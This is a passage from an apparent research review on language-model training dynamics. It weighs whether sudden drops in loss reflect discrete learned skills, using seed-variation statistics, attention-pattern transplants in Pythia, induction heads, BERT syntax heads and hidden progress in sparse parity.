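One reason to expect regular timing is that chance averages out over many examples. In a simulation by Michaud, skills that needed many examples were learned in a more consistent order across runs. If a network learns a skill after seeing $n$ relevant examples, and these turn up at random, the standard deviation of the learning time is $1/\sqrt n$ of its mean. The last column of the table compares two skills that need the same number of examples, where examples of one turn up 10% more often.

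| Examples needed | Spread of the learning time | Chance that the network learns the rarer skill first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 48% |
| 10 | 32% | 42% |
| 100 | 10% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 2% |

If two skills each need only one example, the order in which a run learns them is nearly random, but if each needs 1,000 examples, nearly every run learns them in the same order. A fact that helps with one token in a billion comes up only about 300 times in Pythia's training text. If a network needs 100 examples to learn that fact, it will learn it around step 48,000, give or take almost 5,000 steps. The spread is slightly smaller when different seeds reshuffle the same text. Facts that need fewer examples would have less regular timing, and differences in the initial weights would add to the spread for all facts.

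Wang and colleagues provide some causal evidence that the supply of examples controls the timing. On their arithmetic task, they resumed training from a checkpoint and added 10 percentage points to the training-data share of examples the model was about to learn. The model then learned the test examples earlier, but the height of the humps hardly changed. With ordinary text, a similar change made the validation loss fall 11% faster.

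The text also leads every network to learn tokens in a similar order. In the 1.5B experiment, tokens from books, papers and general web pages tended to come first, and code last. Tokens that were rare or predictable only from a long context came later. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports a similar progression in more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with three different architectures and 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then those of progressively longer word sequences. Three simple properties explained up to 98% of the variance in the predictions: the word's frequency, its probability given the preceding few words, and its similarity in meaning to the context.

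These shared phases could make many drops recur at similar steps even if the model isn't learning discrete skills. If all networks begin to use three-word sequences at about the same time, the loss on a token that depends on one such sequence will tend to fall around that time in every run. Reproducible timing is therefore good evidence against chance but weaker evidence for quanta. The three properties leave only a small part of the variance unexplained, but that part may come from the rare tokens that matter most here. On some prompts chosen for a particular skill, the timing does appear random.

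### From steady timing to a drop between sizes

If learning times vary little between seeds at each model size, scaling curves from nearly all seeds should show the same sharp drop in loss. Suppose a token's average learning time is 200,000 steps at 160M and 100,000 steps at 410M, and training stops at step 143,000. With a spread of 10% between seeds, 0.2% of the 160M runs and practically all of the 410M runs learn the token before training stops. Almost any pair of runs, one of each size, then shows the same sharp drop.

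With a spread of 50%, about 28% of the 160M runs and 81% of the 410M runs learn the token, so the losses form two groups at both sizes. Both calculations assume that learning times follow a bell curve and that every run would eventually learn the token.

The results of Chang and colleagues don't show which spread is more realistic. Their correlation of 0.84 means that the spread between runs, on a logarithmic scale, is about 40% of the spread between tokens. If tokens typically differ by a factor of two in training steps, one token's age of acquisition varies between runs by a factor of about 1.3. The factor could be larger for late drops, because the age of acquisition mostly reflects the early fall in loss. Timing the late drops in all ten PolyPythias seeds would show whether the spread of learning times at each model size predicts how many seeds have a low loss at the end of training.

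## Whether something changes inside the model when the loss drops

A loss curve shows when a prediction improved, but not what changed in the network. For a few skills, researchers have found that a particular mechanism forms at the same step as the drop, and that copying it from a checkpoint after the drop into one before it makes the drop happen earlier. If the drop were only a random fluctuation, no particular mechanism would need to form at that step, and copying one would not be expected to make the drop happen earlier.

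Most of this work concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one. These weights, which add up to 1, are the head's attention pattern. The head then passes on a mix of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A separate set of numbers, the values, determines what information the head takes from each position.

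### Timing single predictions in fifty runs

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues measured when in training models learned four single-token predictions, using all ten seeds at each of the five smallest Pythia sizes. Each task is one prompt with one correct next token. In the main task, the prompt is a string that runs from "1" to "9", followed by the same string without its last token, so the correct answer is "9". In the other three, the correct answers are the rest of a word that appeared earlier, the next number in a list, and the right one of two names (Mary rather than John).

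They counted a task as learned if the correct token was the model's top prediction at the final checkpoint. They found when this first happened with a binary search, which tests the middle checkpoint and then keeps halving the remaining range. The search relies on a model never losing a correct answer once it has it, and they checked this assumption. They defined the learning time as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

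Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, but all ten models at 160M and all ten at 410M did. Successful runs learned it at scattered points in training, with larger models learning it earlier on average. This pattern seems to fit the account of scattered jumps best.

Dating a drop in loss by when the correct token becomes the model's top prediction can be misleading. If the token's probability rises from 0.29 to 0.31 while its strongest rival stays at 0.30, it becomes the top prediction, but its loss falls by only 0.1 bits. If its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.29, its loss falls by about 8 bits, but it is still in second place. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues plot, the correct token's probability stays very low and then jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints. However, most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the jump could have taken several hundred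 steps.

### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then tested what had changed between the last checkpoint that failed and the first that succeeded. They used a form of activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run.

1. **Record.** Give the prompt to the later checkpoint and save the attention pattern of every head.
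2. **Replace one pattern.** Give the same prompt to the earlier checkpoint, but make one head use its pattern from the later one. The head's values and the rest of the network stay as they were.
3. **Measure.** Record how much the probability of the correct token changes, then repeat this for every head.
4. **Filter.** Discard heads whose weight on the first token of the prompt increased at every position. Many heads develop this habit during training, and it says little about the task.
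5. **Combine.** Take the 16 remaining heads with the largest effects and replace all their patterns at once.

Replacing all 16 of the earlier checkpoint's attention patterns with the later one's recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. Replacing fewer had a weaker effect, so the change was spread over several heads. On the repetition task, two heads went from nearly uniform patterns to recognisable ones. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. On the task with two names, one head moved most of its attention weight from John to Mary.

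Random variation in the measured loss would not produce this result. The earlier checkpoint lacked mainly the information about which positions to use, and already had nearly everything else it needed. The transplant shows that something real changed in one run, but it doesn't show that another seed would change at the same step, so the timing could still be due to chance.

The result is somewhat weaker because the 16 heads were tested on the same prompt used to choose them. Picking the 16 most helpful of the 410M model's 384 heads in this way exaggerates their effect, and choosing tokens for their large drops introduces the same kind of bias. A good control would repeat the whole procedure on two neighbouring checkpoints from the plateau. If the best 16 heads raised the probability only slightly there, selection could not explain the large effect at the drop.

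Comparing different copying prompts in the same 410M model provides a partial check. The sets of 16 heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average (shared heads as a fraction of all heads in either set), compared with about 5% for random sets. The overlap ranged from 46% in the default run to 7% in seed 9, which is barely above chance. The comparison included only the seven of ten models that solved every copying prompt. All ten solved the main prompt, so the success probability is lower for copying in general than for that prompt.

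Within a single run, the model also learned different copying prompts at different times. In the simplest version of the quanta theory, the loss should drop at the same time on all tokens that depend on the same single quantum. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that one circuit does the copying while others control when it is used, and that a model may learn these circuits at different times. If so, even a copying prompt is polygenic, meaning that it depends on several quanta, and its loss drops sharply when the model learns the last one it needs.

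We can't tell from four hand-picked tasks how many drops in ordinary text have such a cause. For instance, the loss on a token that depends on a rare fact might drop when the network stores the fact rather than when any attention pattern forms.

### A task where the right pattern is known

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task that does. Each example consists of 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits. Every output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. In matrix form,

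$$y = Ax \bmod 2$$

where each row of $A$ contains three ones that mark the relevant inputs for one output. The matrix stays the same throughout a run, so the network has to discover it.

The total loss of a one-layer network with eight attention heads fell in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. Baherwani and colleagues split the loss by output bit and found that each drop happened as the network learned a single row of the target matrix. During one drop, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from almost uniform attention to focusing on the inputs in that row.

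They then directed the network to the relevant inputs. An attention head computes a score for each position and turns the scores into weights, so they added a constant to the scores of the positions marked in $A$. With this change, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant inputs per output, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while training with the added scores converged in under 1,000. The delay therefore came from finding the relevant inputs, since the network quickly learned to compute the output from them.

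A second task varied the length of the text, using a cellular automaton. This is a row of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule for where to attend stays simple however long the row is, yet longer rows gave longer plateaus. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When attention was made to favour the correct positions, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length.

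These are causal results about plateaus, but Baherwani and colleagues built both tasks so that attention would be the hard part. The results support the interpretation of the Pythia transplants, but they don't show that attention is the usual bottleneck in language.

### Induction heads

The best-studied example of a mechanism that forms during training is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. It needs a partner in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains A followed by B:

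1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of B now also carries the information that A came before.
2. When A appears again, the induction head searches for a position with that information, finds B, and raises B's probability as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short period early in training. At the same time, the training loss showed a visible bump, and the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, as measured by the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. The change shows up in the average loss because repetition helps with so many tokens.

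Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture in ways that affected whether and when the heads could form, and the improvement changed correspondingly. In small models, disabling the heads after training removed much of the ability to use earlier text. They call the causal evidence strong for small attention-only models, but for large models, the evidence that these heads account for most of the ability was only correlational.

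By November 2025, it was possible to predict when the heads would form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models, including six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. If each update uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, the heads begin to form after about

$$U = e^{13.26}\,B^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.62}$$

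updates. For Pythia this gives roughly 400. When they fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variance. Adding model size did not improve it.

They repeated six of the training set-ups with three seeds each and found little variation. Their reported spreads appear to be in base-10 logarithms of the number of updates. If so, the standard deviations range from about 2% to 16% of the learning time. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, and the checkpoints were too far apart to measure small differences well. Around the time the heads formed, the gap between neighbouring checkpoints was about 11% to 79% of the training so far. Fitting straight lines through the checkpoints gives a finer estimate of when the heads formed, but could also hide some of the variation.

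If models of every size form induction heads by about step 400 and then train for another 140,000 steps, the heads will not make the final loss on a scaling curve drop from one model size to the next. Only skills that larger models learn earlier, or that small models never learn, can cause such a drop. Copying in the prompts of Baherwani and colleagues behaves like such a skill, even though copying is what induction heads do. One possible reason is that the smallest Pythia models have only 14 and 31 million parameters, while the smallest model Aoyama and colleagues studied has 50 million. Another is that forming the head is not enough to make the right token the top prediction in a particular text.

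### Syntax in masked language models

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a similar sequence in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. In all three of their seeds, the average loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. As the fall began, some attention heads abruptly began connecting grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The models then became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

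The order of events doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, so Chen and colleagues trained models with a loss penalty for attention between grammatically related words. These models never showed the jump in grammatical ability. After 100,000 steps, they chose the grammatical sentence in 67% of pairs, compared with 74% for normal models. This is stronger evidence than removing heads from a finished model, because a finished model may rely on parts that it didn't need in order to learn.

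Even so, the penalised models had their own sharp drop in loss at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to use distant words more and grammar less. A drop in loss at a given step is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism behind it.

They also tested whether the training procedure had created the drop. If the weights happen to move unusually far per step for a while, gradual learning gets squeezed into a short stretch of the horizontal axis. They replotted the curves against three measures of how far the weights had moved:

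- the overall size of the weights,
- their distance from the initial weights,
- the approximate length of the path they had taken, from adding up the distances between checkpoints.

The drop remained abrupt on all three. The jumps in attention and grammar also remained when continuous scores replaced pass/fail ones. Chen and colleagues still caution that such transitions might disappear with a different architecture or better optimiser settings.

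Among 25 finished BERT models trained with different seeds, those with stronger grammatical attention did not have lower loss or better grammar. This is compatible with the experiment if every model had enough grammatical attention that more made no difference. Comparing finished models can therefore miss a mechanism that was essential during training.

### Hidden progress

Gradual learning can also produce an abrupt fall in loss. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on sparse parity. For almost all of them, the loss stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then fell quickly. Sparse parity is like a single subtask of multitask sparse parity, and each output bit in the linear-map task of Baherwani and colleagues is also a problem of this kind.

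In a million trials, Barak and colleagues saw no run succeed almost immediately. If the network found the right bits by random search, as such a curve might suggest, a few lucky runs should have done so. Runs with the same initial weights but different training examples converged at similar times, while runs with different initial weights converged at very different times. The initial weights apparently determined much of the timing.

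The networks' weights moved steadily throughout the plateau. The training examples moved the weights on the relevant bits slightly more than the other weights, and this difference built up long before it affected the answers.

A simplified network that Barak and colleagues analysed shows why the loss stays flat. The input bits form three groups with one relevant bit in each, and the output is the product of three weighted sums. All the weights start at 1. On average, training changes only the weights on the relevant bits, and each of these grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. Since they stay equal, their common value $w$ follows

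$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

where $t$ runs from 0 towards 1. Halfway through, the relevant weights have already doubled. But with 100 bits per group, the other 99 weights add random noise of about 10 to each sum, so a relevant weight of 2 makes almost no difference to the answer. The error is still above 49% after about two thirds of the training time. With 10,000 bits per group, it stays there for about 97% of the time.

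Attention can hide progress in the same way. Suppose a head chooses among 100 positions, and the right position's score rises steadily from 0 to 8 while the others stay at 0. The weight on the right position goes from 1% to 7% in the first quarter of the rise, from 7% to 80% in the next half, and from 80% to 97% in the last quarter. An attention pattern that changes abruptly between two Pythia checkpoints could therefore come from scores that had been rising for much longer. One could test this by tracking the scores as well as the weights, and by moving the later attention patterns into progressively earlier checkpoints from the plateau.

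Hidden progress means that an abrupt drop in loss need not reflect an abrupt event in learning. It doesn't support the noise account, because the drop in sparse parity is real and recurs in run after run, and its timing depends on a measurable process. Hidden progress also raises doubts about an explanation that Baherwani and colleagues offer for why more attention heads speed up learning, which is that each head searches independently for the right pattern. If the search were purely random, widening the network should keep shortening it, but Barak and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off. More heads could still help by making it more likely that at least one starts with favourable weights.

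### Why some mechanisms form on schedule

A mechanism can develop at about the same time across seeds but in different layers. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how models work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In nine seeds of Pythia-14M, attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head with the strongest such attention was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Disabling the heads they identified clearly hurt the default 14M model. In the 410M model the effect was about 30 times smaller, perhaps because other heads did the same job.

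| Change | Models | Seeds | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form (Aoyama and colleagues) | Small GPT-2 models | 3 in each of six set-ups | Standard deviation of roughly 2% to 16% |
| Repeated sequences continued (Howe) | Small two-layer transformers | 30 | Steps 5,650 to 7,400 |
| Grammatical attention and loss drop (Chen and colleagues) | BERT | 3 | About steps 20,000 to 30,000 |
| Attention to disambiguating words (Rivière and Trott) | Pythia-14M | 9 | Steps 1,000 to 2,000 |
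| Copying prompt (Baherwani and colleagues) | Pythia, 14M to 410M | 10 at each size | Scattered; some small models never learn it |

Frequency may explain the difference, though this is conjecture. Repetition and basic grammar occur in almost every text, so chance averages out over many examples, whereas a particular prompt may depend on something rarer. In the closest test, Aoyama and colleagues varied how many training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the induction heads stronger but had no statistically significant effect on when they formed. Aoyama and colleagues also found that, in artificial text, the heads may not form if repeated pairs are too rare or too unreliable. Neither experiment measured whether timing varies more across seeds for rarer patterns.

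Difficulty may matter too. In the artificial tasks of Baherwani and colleagues, longer texts led to longer plateaus, and a longer plateau gives small differences in initial weights more time to grow into large differences in timing. But they measured the length of the plateaus, not how much it varied between seeds, so this is also conjecture. In the linear-map task, every output bit appears in every example and depends on three inputs, so the bits are practically equal in frequency and difficulty. Models trained from different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times, as one would expect if chance determines order and timing when frequency and difficulty are equal.

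Part of the contrast may come from how the studies measure timing. Aoyama and colleagues score an induction head on random sequences of tokens, while Baherwani and colleagues record when one token overtakes the alternatives in a single prompt. Models learn different copying prompts at different times even within a run, so the average timing over many prompts would probably vary less between seeds than the timing of any one prompt. Dating the induction heads and several hundred copying prompts in the same fifty PolyPythias runs would show how much of the contrast comes from measurement. If the heads formed on schedule in every seed while the prompts still dropped at scattered times, the randomness would have to come from whatever else each prompt requires.
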